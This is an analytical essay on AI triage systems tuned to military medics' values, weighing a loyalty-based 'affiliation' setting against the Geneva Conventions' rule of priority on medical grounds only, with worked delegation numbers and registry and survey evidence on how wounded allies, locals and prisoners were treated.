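Delegating triage decisions to an AI saves time only if those decisions cause the delay. A medic alone with four bleeding casualties may spend far longer applying tourniquets than choosing whom to treat. A system might help more when its user has little medical training, or when a commander has to sort reports on dozens of casualties at once. In those cases, the benefit comes from the system's expertise or speed. Copying the user's loyalty to one unit improves neither, so it can save lives only by persuading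 people to use a system they otherwise would not use.

### Whose trust counts

People can trust a system that does not deserve it. Cohn and colleagues largely rule out this possibility by defining an AI's trustworthiness by its alignment score. By that definition, a system fitted to a medic who neglects prisoners is highly trustworthy for that medic. A system fitted to an enemy medic with the same habit would be just as trustworthy for the enemy medic, though the two systems would rank the same casualties in opposite orders. DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes a more demanding goal, which is AI that people are "willing to trust" and would "not be foolish" to trust.

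Shared priorities give the user a legitimate reason to trust the system, because a surgeon who has to answer for its decisions needs to be able to predict them.

Patients whom the surgeon would pass over have no such reason to trust the system. In the *ALIGN* scenario, the thief had the worse injuries but was treated second because of a setting for moral desert. A medic who agrees with that setting may trust the system more after seeing the decision, but the thief has good reason to trust it less.

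Civilian researchers have paid more attention to the people being triaged. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study, includes patients in the trust relationship with health professionals and the AI. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* discusses DARPA's triage research and argues that developers must consider whether the people affected by the AI's decisions will accept it. The article also describes a hope that such systems would remove human bias rather than copy it. A wounded prisoner cannot choose another medic or switch the system off, so the prisoner's distrust would never show up in figures on how often medics use it.

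### Delegating to a partial but accurate system

It can make sense to delegate to someone with different values if they are better at the job. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about investing. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyze when delegating is rational. In their model, a principal either makes a decision alone or leaves it to an agent. Whether the principal should delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options open to it.

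Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal who would delegate every possible decision to an agent must agree with the agent's preferences between actions after learning its beliefs and values. If they disagreed about two actions, the principal should keep the decision between them. An army that let a partial system triage every possible mix of casualties would therefore have to endorse the system's partiality in every case.

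For a limited range of decisions, the agent's mistakes only have to cost less on average than the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues consider choices between accepting and refusing a gamble. The expected cost of following a decision rule D is

L(D) = Σ π(ω) ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g).

Here ω is a possible state of the world, π(ω) is the probability the principal assigns to it, g(ω) is the payoff of gamble g in that state, and μ describes how often each gamble comes up. The integral covers only the gambles that D gets wrong, by accepting a loss or refusing a gain. If the principal and the agent would face the same gambles, the principal should delegate when the agent's L is no higher than the principal's. In triage, the gamble could be treating a stranger before a comrade, and the payoff would be the change in expected survivors.

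Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 incidents requires a choice between two casualties, and that choosing the one who would benefit less reduces the expected number of survivors by 0.4. In ten incidents, the choice is between a comrade and an enemy who would benefit more. In the other 90, both casualties are from the same side. Medics misjudge who would benefit more 30% of the time, and AI systems 10% of the time. A partial medic or system always treats the comrade before the enemy.

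| Who decides | Expected lives lost to wrong choices, 10 enemy cases | Expected lives lost to wrong choices, 40 enemy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial medic | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Partial medic | 14.8 | 23.2 |
| Partial system | 7.6 | 18.4 |
| Impartial system | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If ten of the 100 cases are enemy, the partial system gets all ten wrong, plus nine of the other 90, for an expected loss of 19 × 0.4 = 7.6. The medic's expected loss is 12.0, so an impartial medic who wanted the most survivors and had no better system available should delegate to it. With 40 enemy cases, the system's expected loss would rise to 18.4, and the medic should keep the decision. The break-even point is about 22 enemy cases. The same system could therefore reduce losses at an aid station that treats mostly its own troops but increase them at one that receives many prisoners.

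The averages do not show that the loss falls on the enemy. In the ten enemy cases, the partial system puts the enemy second every time, while the impartial system would do so about once. The model also treats both parties as consistent maximisers of expected utility, but Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems built on neural networks may not be.

### If medics refuse an impartial system

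A triage system saves no lives if medics refuse to use it. If they would use only a system that favors the same patients they do, a partial system could save more lives than an impartial one that makes better decisions.

In the invented example with ten enemy cases, replacing a partial medic with the impartial system saves 10.8 lives per 100 incidents, and replacing the medic with the partial system saves 7.2. Medics would therefore have to use the partial system 1.5 times as often to save as many people. If they used the partial system in 80% of incidents and the impartial one in 50%, the partial system would save slightly more lives, 5.8 compared with 5.4. With 40 enemy cases, the partial system saves 4.8 lives and the impartial one 19.2, so medics would have to use the partial system four times as often.

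The trust studies don't give these rates. A correlation of .22 between alignment and trust can't be converted into a rate of use, and the baseline in McVay's evaluation was not designed to be impartial or presented to medics as impartial.

Medics may also trust a tool for reasons unrelated to loyalty. A senior cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that an AI worked safely in the hospital's own patients. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked with an AI agent in simulated firefighting, and their moral trust was higher when the agent had less autonomy. It is less clear that explanations increase trust. Participants in the pilot by Smith and colleagues gave lower trust ratings when they saw no explanation, but the difference could have been due to chance (p =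 .10). Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a user's own criteria can steer the user's decisions, especially when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible.

A partial medic may also have less reason to refuse an impartial system than the objection assumes. Suppose the medic thinks it is always right to treat the comrade first, and minds every wrong choice equally. With ten enemy cases, the medic working alone makes 27 wrong choices by this standard, all of them misjudged injuries among casualties from the same side. The impartial system makes 18, nine by treating the enemy first and nine by misjudging injuries, so it is better than working alone even by the medic's own values. With 40 enemy cases, the system makes 42 wrong choices and the medic makes 18, so the medic has reason to refuse it. Medics are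 therefore most likely to refuse the system where there are many enemy wounded, which is also where a partial system would lose the most lives.

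## What the law of war means by impartial care

The law of war sets the same standard for every user of a triage system, whereas an alignment score compares the system only with its user. The main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, and the two Additional Protocols of 1977. The United States has ratified the Conventions but neither Protocol. The United Kingdom, where Dstl ran its trial, has ratified the Conventions and both Protocols. Customary law, which comes from the general practice of states, also binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role under the Conventions, published a numbered list of customary rules in 2005.

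Four provisions deal directly with the order of treatment:

| Provision | Whom it covers | Permitted reasons for priority |
|---|---|---|
| First Geneva Convention, Article 12 | Wounded and sick members of armed forces, in wars between states | "Only urgent medical reasons" |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 10 | All wounded and sick people, including civilians, in wars between states | Medical grounds only |
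| Additional Protocol II, Article 7 | All wounded and sick people, in civil wars | Medical grounds only |
| Customary Rule 110 | All wounded and sick people, in both kinds of war | Medical grounds only |

Article 12 also prohibits any "adverse distinction" in care founded on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. A lawyer could argue about whether platoon membership is similar to nationality. The Protocols and Rule 110 leave less room for that argument because they allow distinctions only on medical grounds.

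The difference matters most in civil wars. Article 3 of all four Conventions requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded without adverse distinction. Its list of forbidden grounds, which The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces, includes race, religion and wealth but not nationality or political opinion. The ICRC's *Commentary of 2016, Article 3* (2016) explains that Protocol II and customary law supplement this minimum.

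### What the commentaries add

Courts and military lawyers rely on the ICRC's commentaries, although the commentaries do not bind states. According to the 1952 commentary on Article 12, an army must treat wounded enemies the same way it treats its own wounded. The duty applies to individual soldiers too, so an infantryman who comes upon a wounded enemy must give what care he can and try to hand the person over to a medical unit.

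According to the same commentary, the drafters wrote "adverse" distinction to leave room for favourable treatment of enemy wounded, and for differences such as extra heating for prisoners used to a tropical climate. Earlier versions of the Convention had ruled out only distinctions by nationality, and the drafters added other grounds after the Second World War.

The commentary illustrates the priority rule with the example of a medical service overwhelmed by wounded from both sides. The doctors first treat patients for whom delay "might be fatal or at any rate prejudicial", then those who can wait.

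The ICRC's updated *Commentary on the First Geneva Convention* of 2016 says that the decisive test of whether someone counts as wounded is whether they need medical care. *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* quotes this passage to explain when soldiers may no longer attack an enemy. The person must also refrain from hostile acts, so a wounded soldier who keeps firing is not yet protected. Neither condition depends on which side the person is on.

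Article 12 says that medical reasons "authorize" priority, which is the language of permission. The ICRC's *Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention*, on war at sea, discusses the identical sentence under the heading "Permitted prioritization regarding medical treatment". An army that treated people simply in the order they arrived would avoid favouritism, but this practice would be hard to reconcile with the Protocols, which require the care each patient's condition demands "with the least possible delay". A patient with a blocked airway needs care within minutes but could be left waiting behind someone with a broken wrist.

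### When a patient is in a party's power

Article 12 places the duty of care on the party "in whose power" the wounded person is. A prisoner at an aid station plainly qualifies. On the 1952 reading, a wounded enemy also qualifies if a soldier finds them on the battlefield and can safely reach them. An enemy casualty behind enemy lines does not qualify, even if a drone has found them.

An AI system might have all three on one list, because it works from reports and does not need to be near the patients. Its developers would have to record who has control of each casualty as well as which side the casualty is on, because it is lawful to leave an unreachable enemy off the treatment list but not a prisoner in the next tent.

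Control is harder to determine when the wounded are civilians. The London research institute Chatham House notes that the Conventions do not specify who must treat them, and that the duties of forces fighting abroad are particularly unclear. During the battle for Mosul in 2016–17, neither the Kurdish nor the Iraqi authorities took charge of treating civilians who fled the city, and the international coalition could treat only its own troops. Lawyers nevertheless agree that once wounded civilians are in a force's control, the force may not discriminate in treating them.

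### Choices among a force's own wounded

The affiliation attribute often concerns a choice between two friendly soldiers, such as a platoon mate and a stranger from another battalion. It is less clear whether the law covers that choice, since its usual purpose is to protect people from the enemy.

The texts support the view that the duty of impartial care covers a party's own wounded as well as the enemy's. Protocol I covers the wounded "to whichever Party they belong", and Chatham House reads the protections as the same for both groups. If an army must abandon wounded to the enemy, Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention requires it to leave some medical staff with them, and most of those wounded would be its own.

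A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, also concludes that armies owe medical care to their own troops under both the law of war and human rights law. It draws on the International Criminal Court's case against the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda, in which the appeals judges held that soldiers can commit the war crimes of rape and sexual slavery against members of their own force. The ruling was controversial, but even some of its harshest critics accepted the judges' observation that a force can commit serious violations against its own wounded.

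A force's duty to care for its own wounded is therefore fairly well established. The wording of the priority rule implies that it also governs the order in which they are treated, but the authorities say much less about this, and their examples mostly concern friend and enemy. If the rule is read literally, a medic who treats a platoon mate before a worse-hurt soldier from another battalion breaks it, even though no enemy is involved. On that reading, an army could not make a high affiliation setting lawful by using it only on its own troops.

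### What counts as a medical reason

"Urgent medical reasons" could mean severity, medical benefit or both. The test in the 1952 commentary is the harm that delay would do, though the commentary uses neither term. This is close to the rule of medical benefit, since delay does little harm to a patient who will almost certainly die either way, however severe the wound.

The test does not settle which of the two soldiers in the earlier example to treat first. The more badly wounded soldier has less to gain from surgery, but delay could be fatal to both, so the commentary would put both in the first group without ranking them.

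Military practice fills this gap by considering how much patients would benefit from treatment. NATO's definition of triage includes the likelihood of survival, and its stated aim is medical care "of the greatest benefit to the largest number". The Protocols refer to medical grounds without the word "urgent", and a patient's prospects are a medical fact, which counts against reading "urgent" in Article 12 to mean that only how soon a patient will die matters. The law is better read as allowing triage by urgency or by benefit and leaving the choice to medical judgment. A system fitted to a surgeon's view of how to weigh severity against benefit would therefore raise no problem under these provisions.

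Treatment priority must still be based on benefit to the patient. A soldier's early return to duty benefits the army, so it is not a medical reason for treating that soldier first, whatever the moral case for reverse triage. Article 12 supports this reading because its drafters made an exception for military needs in the paragraph on abandoned casualties, which applies only "as far as military considerations permit", but made none in the priority rule. A special report on ethics from the Simons Center (2026) calls the international rules a "bundle of contradictions" that in places leaves room for mission-centred thinking, but it also says that mission-first triage appears to conflict with the law.

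Blame is also not a medical reason for treating one patient before another. According to the 1952 commentary, even a criminal or an irregular fighter is entitled to the care their condition requires. In Kitware's example, the fitted system has a high merit setting and puts the victim ahead of the more seriously injured bomber. In an armed conflict, if the bomber were in the medic's hands and no longer fighting, that choice would break the priority rule and the baseline system's would not.

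Even a system that ranks patients by predicted medical benefit can favour one side's wounded. Suppose an army evacuates its own casualties to a surgical hospital within an hour and sends prisoners to a camp clinic. A model trained on the results would predict lower survival for prisoners, and a system that ranked by predicted benefit would then treat them later. Part of the difference would come from how the army had chosen to treat prisoners, though the ranking would look medical. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, suggest defining bias as skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours", and this ranking would fit that definition.

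### Whether nationality may break a tie

The hardest case for the rule is when an enemy prisoner and an allied soldier have the same wounds and the same prospects. No medical reason favours either, and one of them has to be treated first.

A defender of the tie-break can argue that the priority rule does not apply to ties. The rule stops other considerations from displacing medical ones, and in a tie there is no medical reason to prefer one patient over another. A coin toss is also non-medical, so if the rule excluded every non-medical way of choosing, the medic could treat nobody.

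The Protocols prohibit distinguishing among patients on non-medical grounds. A coin toss does not depend on any feature of the patients, and neither does starting with the nearer one, unless prisoners are always kept further away. Choosing by nationality does distinguish among them, and nationality is the ground that the treaties have excluded for longest. Such a choice is also adverse, because it leaves the prisoner with a lower chance of survival than a coin toss would.

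The wording of the Protocols and Rule 110 rules out using nationality to break a tie. Article 12 alone leads to the same conclusion because it bans adverse distinction by nationality, but this requires arguing that breaking a tie this way counts as adverse. The 1952 commentary does not discuss exact ties, so this is an inference from the rule, not an established application of it.

The 1952 commentary's reading of "adverse" would seem to allow a tie-break in the enemy's favour, while the Protocols would not. That reading also fits poorly with the view that a force's own wounded have equal protection, since putting the enemy first is adverse to the force's own wounded.

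False ties also become a legal problem when software does the triage. A hurried medic who cannot tell which of two patients would gain more from treatment has no medical reason to prefer either, but a system that has estimated their gains at 60 and 40 percentage points does. If the system still treats the patients as tied because both are classed as "immediate", and then chooses by affiliation, it ignores a medical reason and relies on one the law forbids.

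### Shortage and evacuation

The Protocols require care "to the fullest extent practicable". This limits how much care a party must provide, and how soon, but it does not relax the rule on who is treated first. Chatham House describes the duty to provide care as an obligation of means, which depends on resources, and the prohibition of adverse distinction as absolute. A medic with one tourniquet and two bleeding patients may lawfully leave one without it, but may not choose between them by their uniforms.

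Armies also have the most room to favour their own indirectly during shortages. They can issue eligibility rules, which determine whom a medical facility will admit, or hold back supplies for casualties they expect later. The 1952 commentary quotes an earlier commentator as saying that an army that must leave medical staff with its abandoned wounded has to provide for present needs "without keeping back the means of relieving future casualties". The passage concerns retreats, and whether it extends to a blood bank is open to argument. But a system that kept blood for the next wounded comrade, rather than for whoever will need it most, would put a comrade who has not yet been hurt ahead of a prisoner who is bleeding.

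Article 12 refers to the order of "treatment", and evacuation comes under a somewhat different rule. *Wounded and Sick Persons*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, cites customary Rule 109, which requires parties to search for, collect and evacuate the wounded whenever circumstances permit, without adverse distinction. An army can therefore lawfully delay an evacuation because the route is unsafe, or because it has no guard for a prisoner, provided it has not created a shortage of guards in order to leave prisoners behind. The duty is weaker for civilians in besieged areas, where the parties need only try to agree on an evacuation.

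NATO's definition of triage covers both treatment and evacuation, and McVay and colleagues tested people on both. Using a single ranking for the two would blur the legal difference between them. But when patients must be flown to the only surgeon, the order of evacuation determines the order of surgery. An army that chose whom to evacuate by nationality could not easily defend itself by arguing that the decision was about transport rather than treatment.

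### The four casualties under the law

In the earlier example, the medic has reached all four casualties, and the enemy is already a prisoner, so the rule covers all four.

| Choice | Reason | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| A (prisoner) or D (ally) before the others | They gain most from treatment | Lawful, and settled |
| B (comrade) before A | Loyalty to the unit | Unlawful, and settled |
| B before D | Loyalty to the unit | Unlawful on the wording, though authorities rarely discuss choices within friendly forces |
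| D before A | A is an enemy | Unlawful on the better reading, by inference |
| C (drone operator) first | The mission needs C | Unlawful on the wording, though some military writers see room for the mission |
| D before A | A fired the shell | Unlawful, since blame is not a medical reason |

The medic's reason matters as much as the choice. A medic who treats the less seriously wounded patient first because she sincerely believes that patient's wound is worse has made a medical mistake but has not drawn a forbidden distinction.

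### Who answers for a system's settings

Legal writing on military AI has mostly been about choosing targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* concentrates on autonomous weapons and targeting software. The closest recent work on care, Lewis and Wiheba's *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (2026), uses relief convoys and aid distribution as its examples. Applying the law to a triage system therefore means reasoning from general rules.

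In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that the law of war applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Davit Khachatryan, writing about that resolution, places responsibility with commanders, engineers and political authorities, because an algorithm has no legal personality and cannot form intent.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible because it answers for the acts of its armed forces, and a breach of the priority rule does not require proof that anyone meant harm. If its medical service treats prisoners last because of a setting, the state has broken its obligation, whether a general chose the setting or a contractor left it on by mistake.

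A commander who orders the use of an affiliation setting on mixed casualties is responsible for that order. It is less clear whether a commander who merely fails to notice the setting is responsible. Under international criminal law, commanders can be liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and did not act. But when software decides with no human in the loop, there may be no subordinate who committed a crime, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the commander's own decision to deploy the system.

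A medic who uses AI triage still has a personal duty to treat patients impartially, but can fulfil it only with some understanding of the system. Lewis and Wiheba ask whether a legally responsible person can still exercise "cognitive agency", by which they mean knowing what the law requires and trying in good faith to carry it out. They also distinguish outputs that serve as background information from those that officials presume correct or treat as decisive. A medic who can see that affiliation moved a comrade up the list, and accepts the list anyway, shares responsibility for the result. If the system shows only names in order, the medic may not know there is anything to challenge.

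The researchers may have measured someone else's answers, such as those of the senior surgeon in DARPA's example of a support hospital. A surgeon who answered thirty questions about imaginary patients did not order anyone to neglect a prisoner. Responsibility is better assigned to whoever approved using the surgeon's profile, knowing what it contained.

**The developer** is the furthest from the patient. Building a system with an adjustable affiliation setting for research does not in itself breach the priority rule. The case would be stronger against an engineer who knew that a particular army meant to use the setting against prisoners and helped it do so. Even then, the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires that the help be given for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

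Most violations of the priority rule would not be war crimes. Treating a prisoner ten minutes late for a bad reason breaches the Convention, but a person is criminally liable only for something graver, such as wilfully causing great suffering or serious injury. The post on the ICRC's blog suggests that failing to attend to the wounded "could conceivably" meet that test.

### A stored setting as evidence of intent

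When a human medic treats a comrade before a more badly wounded enemy, others usually have to guess the motive. The medic can say the comrade looked worse, and in the confusion of a mass-casualty event this is often believable.

A fitted system leaves a better record of its policy. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu and colleagues set the model's behaviour with instructions in ordinary English. The high-fairness instruction tells the model not to prioritise people "based on their group membership, identity, or prior actions", which is close to a lay version of the legal rule and excludes both affiliation and merit. An investigator who found the opposite, low-fairness instruction in a system that had ranked prisoners could read the policy directly rather than infer it from the results.

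Investigators could also rerun the case with the same casualties but without the affiliation setting to see whether the order changed, which is impossible with a medic. They could repeat the run several times, because a language model's answers can vary. Kitware's distance method is simpler to test, because the stored ratings and the target determine the choice, and anyone can recalculate it. A written explanation from the model is weaker evidence, since the stated reason may not be what produced the decision.

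A record of this kind shows what the system was set to do and perhaps who set it, but not that the medic on duty knew. A high setting also does not prove that a commander meant prisoners to suffer, because the commander may have believed that it would only break ties or only apply to friendly troops. Those beliefs would matter to a criminal charge against the commander but would not excuse the state. An accused commander who had ordered medical priority, tested for it and kept the results would have evidence of good faith that few commanders have for their human medics.

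A system without an affiliation setting can still disadvantage prisoners, as the model trained on unequal hospital care would. Lewis and Wiheba similarly warn that facial recognition at aid sites could amplify "adverse biases configured in the data or the model" and exclude people it fails to recognise. To find such a bias, investigators would have to compare how the system ranks patients from opposing sides who have the same injuries, because no stored instruction would reveal it. An army that never made the comparison could truthfully say it had not known about the bias.

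## What medics and armies do in practice

Medical care in war can depart from need for at least three reasons. A medic may favour a comrade, a commander may order staff to turn certain patients away, or the follow-up care a patient needs may not exist where the patient will go next. A hospital's records can look the same in all three cases, although only the first comes from the medic's own partiality.

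### The eligibility rules in Iraq and Afghanistan

Orders are the easiest of the three to document because armies write them down. In *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war*, the political scientist Michael Gross (2024) describes the rules that coalition hospitals used for local civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. A hospital could admit a civilian only if the patient was in imminent danger of losing life, limb or eyesight, coalition action had directly caused the injury, and the hospital had a bed it did not need for multinational troops. The written rules therefore excluded a child wounded by an insurgent's bomb, even if the hospital had empty beds. Staff stabilised the civilians they admitted, then transferred them to local hospitals.

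The bed condition can favour soldiers who have not yet been hurt, just as holding back blood for the next wounded comrade does. If a hospital has six empty beds and its commander expects six casualties that night, a civilian at the gate has no claim to a bed, even if the beds stay empty.

Hospital commanders did not always follow the orders. Gross reports that, when they had room, they often admitted sick civilians and people hurt in accidents or by insurgents. Many staff hoped for something in return, such as goodwill or information about insurgents, so some of these exceptions depended on what the patient could do for the mission. Other commanders kept to the rules. In Afghanistan in 2011, the commander of a small surgical team with limited resources approved treatment for civilians hurt in a recent firefight, but not for those with work injuries or disease.

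The rules could leave a captured enemy with better care than an ally. In a 2015 essay in *Saving the Enemy?*, an issue of the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces* on military medicine, Gross counts four or five classes of patient who received different care for identical injuries. Detainees were entitled to the same care as coalition soldiers, while Iraqi and Afghan soldiers who fought beside the coalition had to rely on poor local hospitals after their first treatment.

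Gross assessed the rules in the 2017 article *Saving Life, Limb, and Eyesight*. In the abstract, Gross accepts that the bed condition contradicts impartial care but defends it by the special duties people owe to friends, family and comrades. Gross finds no basis in law or military ethics for the condition about coalition fire, but allows that treating civilians injured by that fire may calm resentment. By 2024 Gross was arguing that armies should compensate injured civilians with money and allocate medical care among them by need.

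Paul Bouvier had already criticised Gross's earlier work in the 2015 journal issue. Bouvier argues that strong feelings towards a patient are a reason for more distance, which is why doctors are expected to refer their own relatives to colleagues. He also wants medical decisions to be independent of operational command. The argument about feelings applies best to a medic choosing between a friend and a stranger. It is weaker against eligibility rules, which officers wrote in advance for patients they had never met. But the lack of personal ties also weakens Gross's defence, because an American surgeon has no more of a personal bond with a Danish soldier than with an Afghan one, yet the rules reserved beds for the American and Danish armies.

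### NATO's current doctrine and the American reservation

Commanders still have this power under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Medical Support* (2026). Clinical need is the doctrine's primary factor in care and evacuation, and staff should treat all the wounded without discrimination, as far as resources allow. But the operational commander can limit care for non-combatants according to the force's medical capacity, workload and supplies. Staff should generally still give emergency care to someone in acute danger of death if they can. The commander sets the eligibility rules, considering operational requirements as well as ethics and law.

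The United States entered a reservation to this doctrine. It states that American policy and the law of war already determine who must receive treatment, including detainees and enemy prisoners of war, and that giving a NATO commander "the final authority on eligibility" could conflict with them. But the reservation ends with "The USA will follow NATO guidance," so it is hard to tell what an American hospital should do if a NATO commander excluded a group that American policy protects. The United States objected only to giving the commander the final decision, not to eligibility rules themselves.

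### Care that depends on what comes next

For patients who were admitted, the inequality often began at discharge. *Whose side are you on?*, an article on the non-combatant status of military medical staff, cites an American physician who reported giving Iraqis the same emergency care as US troops. Iraqis, however, were not eligible for evacuation to the United States afterwards.

The follow-up care a patient can expect can also affect how surgeons treat them at the start. Gross notes that local patients without access to advanced artificial limbs did not get the reconstructive surgery that American soldiers received. A surgeon with no loyalty to either side might make the same choice, since surgery to prepare a leg for an advanced artificial limb does little for someone who will never get one. The choice is medically sound, but the army helped create the unequal access to follow-up care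 when it decided whom to fly home.

The same reasoning can favour the other side. In *Large-Scale Combat Operations Will Bring New Medical Ethics Challenges*, the army nurse Michael Wissemann (2023) gives a first-hand account from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when forward elements of the US Army's 86th Combat Support Hospital had too few tetanus shots for the American and Iraqi wounded. The staff gave the shots to Iraqis because Americans could get theirs during evacuation or back in the United States. Wissemann calls the decision unpopular but ethical. It follows the rule of medical benefit, since a shot made more difference to patients who would have no later chance to get one.

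There can be good reasons to send local patients to local hospitals. *Clinical Partnering*, a commentary on coalition medics who advise a host nation's military hospitals, points out that local staff should develop their skills by caring for their own patients. This only works where there is a local hospital. *Pediatric Surgical Care in a Dutch Military Hospital in Afghanistan* reports that when Dutch troops deployed to the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2006, its roughly 400,000 people had no functioning provincial hospital and no surgeon. A wounded child referred to local care there would not have had surgery.

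### What the trauma registries show

Armies keep registries of the wounded, which make it possible to compare the care of different groups. Hudson, Staudt and colleagues (2023), in *Patterns of Palliation*, used the US military's registry to study pain relief in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2018. They counted patients who had a record of pain relief before reaching a field hospital:

| Patients | Number | Share with recorded pain relief |
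|---|---|---|
| Afghan forces | 1,087 | 53.0% |
| US military | 2,855 | 31.9% |
| Civilians and others | 2,642 | 23.3% |
| Other coalition forces | 1,550 | 19.3% |

Afghan soldiers rank first, and non-US coalition troops rank below civilians. If American medics had simply favoured their own side, US troops would rank first, probably followed by other coalition troops.

Record-keeping explains some of the pattern. The share of all casualties with recorded pain relief rose from 9.3% in 2010 to 67.6% in 2012, and Hudson and colleagues attribute much of the increase to better documentation. A group with more of its casualties in the later years would therefore show a higher rate of recorded pain relief even if medics had treated everyone alike.

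Hudson and colleagues reduced this problem with a narrower comparison of patients injured after 2011. They matched 265 Afghan soldiers with 497 other patients on age, type of injury, worst injury, risk of shock and whether they had needed a painful procedure. About 31% of the Afghans received ketamine, a strong painkiller and sedative, compared with 19% of the others. The Afghans' odds of receiving it were 1.84 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 2.61). The patients were not matched by year, so changes in practice after 2011 could still account for part of the gap.

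Hudson and colleagues suspect that medics overestimated the pain of patients whose language they did not share. They also mention that patients may have been tolerant to opiates, and that medics may have wanted to sedate them for safe transport at a time when some Afghan soldiers had attacked coalition troops. If that last explanation is right, medics gave the most pain relief to the people they trusted least. How much treatment a group receives is therefore a poor measure of how much medics favour it.

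*Outcomes following penetrating neck injury during the Iraq and Afghanistan conflicts* (Breeze, Bowley and colleagues, 2020) covers 2,186 patients with penetrating neck wounds, drawn from American and British registries for 2003 to 2011. After adjustment for overall injury severity, the odds of death were 1.74 times as high for local people as for coalition troops (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.38). If a coalition soldier had a 6% risk of dying, a local patient with equally severe injuries would have a risk of about 10%.

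This is the strongest quantitative sign that local patients fared worse, but it does not show that surgeons neglected them. The model did not include body armour, previous health or the time a patient took to reach help. It also counted only deaths before patients left the larger military hospitals in the war zone, so it probably excluded soldiers who died after evacuation to Germany. An apparent effect of nationality can reflect many such differences. British troops with these wounds died more often than American troops, before adjustment for severity, and favouritism is an unlikely reason.

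The figures on surgery are just as hard to interpret, because more surgery could reflect worse prospects for the patient. In the American registry, the odds of surgery for a neck wound were 1.54 times as high for US troops as for other patients. The British registry showed no significant difference between British troops and others. Local patients had surgery in 42% of cases in British hospitals and 29% in American ones. Breeze and colleagues attribute the high British figure to the lack of local follow-up care. A surgeon can wait if the patient will stay under observation, but may operate at once if the patient is about to leave for a hospital that cannot provide it.

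Neither study reports separate results for enemy fighters, so they provide little evidence on the comparison that matters most in law. They also cannot measure the effect of the eligibility rules. The American registry covers only patients whom a hospital or surgical team admitted, as *Ketamine Administration in Prehospital Combat Injured Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* explains, so it omits civilians who were turned away. It also has only short-term outcomes for non-Americans.

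### What medics say they do

Interviews can capture some of what the registries miss. Bryn Williams-Jones and colleagues, whose findings also appeared in Ethics and Armed Forces, interviewed 50 Canadian military health professionals who had served on missions in places such as Afghanistan, Bosnia and Haiti. Some described limiting or withholding treatment from Afghan civilians, police and soldiers to save supplies for Canadian and other coalition casualties. The eligibility rules set clear criteria, but the physicians in charge sometimes applied them differently. Many interviewees were frustrated or distressed that local people could not get the same care as Canadians, particularly when transferring a patient to a local hospital meant the patient would die.

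Few of them mentioned a conflict between loyalty to the army and loyalty to patients. Shortages, unequal access and the lack of follow-up care troubled them more. This suggests that orders and scarcity cause more of the unequal care than personal favouritism does, at least in hospitals. The evidence is limited because people may not notice their own favouritism, or may not want to describe it to researchers whose project has the support of their surgeon general. Most of the 50 were also officers, whereas friendship probably has the strongest influence on medics who live with a platoon.

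Military medical staff have been much more open about favouring their own when asked about hypothetical cases. Gross asked an American workshop about a US soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier who each have a gunshot wound to the chest and low oxygen levels, when there is equipment to give only one a chest tube. The participants chose the American "because he's our brother". According to *Combat Casualty Care*, a summary of a book chapter on the case, more than 100 military medical personnel answered the question. Gross calls the answer unequivocal but gives no count, and people may be reluctant to dissent in front of colleagues.

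The two soldiers' injuries were similar, so the workshop tested only whom people choose when medical need is about equal. In a small Israeli survey, Daniel Dakar asked 19 combat medics about a case with unequal injuries, in which several Israeli soldiers were lightly to moderately wounded and one Palestinian was severely wounded. *Teaching Military Medical Ethics* (2010) reports that ten would treat the Israelis first and one would treat the Palestinian first. The other eight would begin by checking that their comrades' lives were not in danger. Some would then stabilise their comrades before treating the Palestinian, and others would treat the Palestinian first.

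Ten of the 19 were therefore prepared to override a clear difference in need. The answers of the other eight are harder to classify, because a medic cannot know who is worst hurt without looking. Checking comrades first gives them an advantage, but only briefly if the medic then goes to the Palestinian. The survey was an unpublished pilot, and 19 people are too few to estimate how common either attitude is. It still shows that medics in one army, facing the same case, can differ in the attitude an affiliation score is meant to measure.

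### Favouritism when a life is at stake

Experiments with civilians show that people can favour their own even where the setting calls for impartiality. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 American students to imagine working in an emergency department after a mass shooting. Two patients were equally close to death, staff could treat only one immediately, and the hospital had no guidelines for choosing. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much each patient deserved to be treated first and how likely they were to choose that patient.

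| Pair of patients | Deserves to go first | Likely to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Own daughter / stranger | 4.35 / 3.55 | 4.48 / 2.50 |
| Own cousin / stranger | 4.25 / 3.63 | 4.03 / 2.66 |
| Policeman who stopped the shooter / shooter | 4.48 / 1.90 | 4.25 / 1.59 |
| Man with a home / homeless man | 3.84 / 3.78 | 3.41 / 3.29 |

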